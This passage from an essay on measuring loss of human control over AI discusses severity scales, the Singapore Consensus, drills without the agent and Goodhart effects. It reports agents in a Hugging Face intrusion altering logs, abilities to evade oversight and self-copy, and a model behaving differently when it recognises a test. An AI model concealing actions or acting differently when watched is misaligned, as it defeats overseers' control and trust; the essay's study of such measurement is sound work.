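| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same behaviour |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several incidents, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
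| 5 | Failed control mechanisms, ineffective corrections, harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people might lose control by gradually surrendering decisions, but their indicators all concern how AI systems behave. The insurer at month 24 could therefore be at Level 0 on their scale, since its agent has never deceived anyone or exceeded its authority. The intrusion at Hugging Face had signs of Level 4, including measurable harm and attempts to alter logs, yet people stopped the agents and regained control. The scale could give useful warning of active loss of control, but it doesn't measure passive loss of control, in which people gradually surrender decisions.

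The Singapore Consensus's section on loss of control also concentrates on AI systems. It recommends assessing whether they have the abilities needed to undermine control, such as evading oversight, persuading people, obtaining money and carrying out cyberattacks, and how readily they use those abilities. It reports progress in measuring some of these abilities separately, for instance by testing whether an agent can copy itself, but describes assessing loss of control as more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. Its definition of loss of control includes people passively ceding control, and it describes understanding gradual disempowerment as valuable, but it proposes no measure of either.

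The Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors, calls for AI companies to measure how they divide research effort between people and AI, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, and whether automated work on safety keeps pace with automated work on capabilities. It says that even basic measures of this kind still need development. A company could report all three without showing whether its researchers could continue their work if it switched the AI off.

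### What could go wrong with the measurements

Much of the data would have to come from the organisations with the most to lose from a bad result. The supplier of an agent can count its actions but can't see whether the customer's staff could replace it. The customer can find out, but may not want its investors to know that its staff can handle only 30 claims a day without the agent. Financial regulators deal with this by demanding and inspecting test results. Most other industries have no comparable regulator that collects such results for AI agents.

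Measurements also change what people do. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once authorities use them for control. If a regulator demanded a minimum override rate, reviewers could meet it by overriding correct decisions. If it demanded a good result on a drill with a known date, the insurer could borrow staff from another department for the day. Surprise drills are harder to prepare for but more disruptive, and in a hospital or a power station they might be too dangerous to run on the live system.

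Tests of the agents can also mislead because some models can recognise a test and behave differently. The Singapore Consensus reports that Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being in a test that Apollo Research decided its evaluations couldn't provide reliable evidence about the model's real alignment. A planted fault that depends on the agent's cooperation could have the same problem. A day without the agent avoids this problem because an agent that is switched off can't influence the result.

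The thresholds have the weakest support. Nobody has followed enough firms to learn which drill results precede a failure to take work back. The levels in *AI Loss of Control Risk* draw on expert discussions and crisis exercises, and nobody has checked them against outcomes. The levels can also be hard to apply. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it harmed a real company in ways that suggest Level 4.

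A firm can work out a threshold from its own circumstances, as the insurer could from its four-week promise, but nobody has worked out the equivalent for a society. Such a threshold might be how many insurers, hospitals or power companies would have to fail their drills in the same year before people could no longer take the work back.
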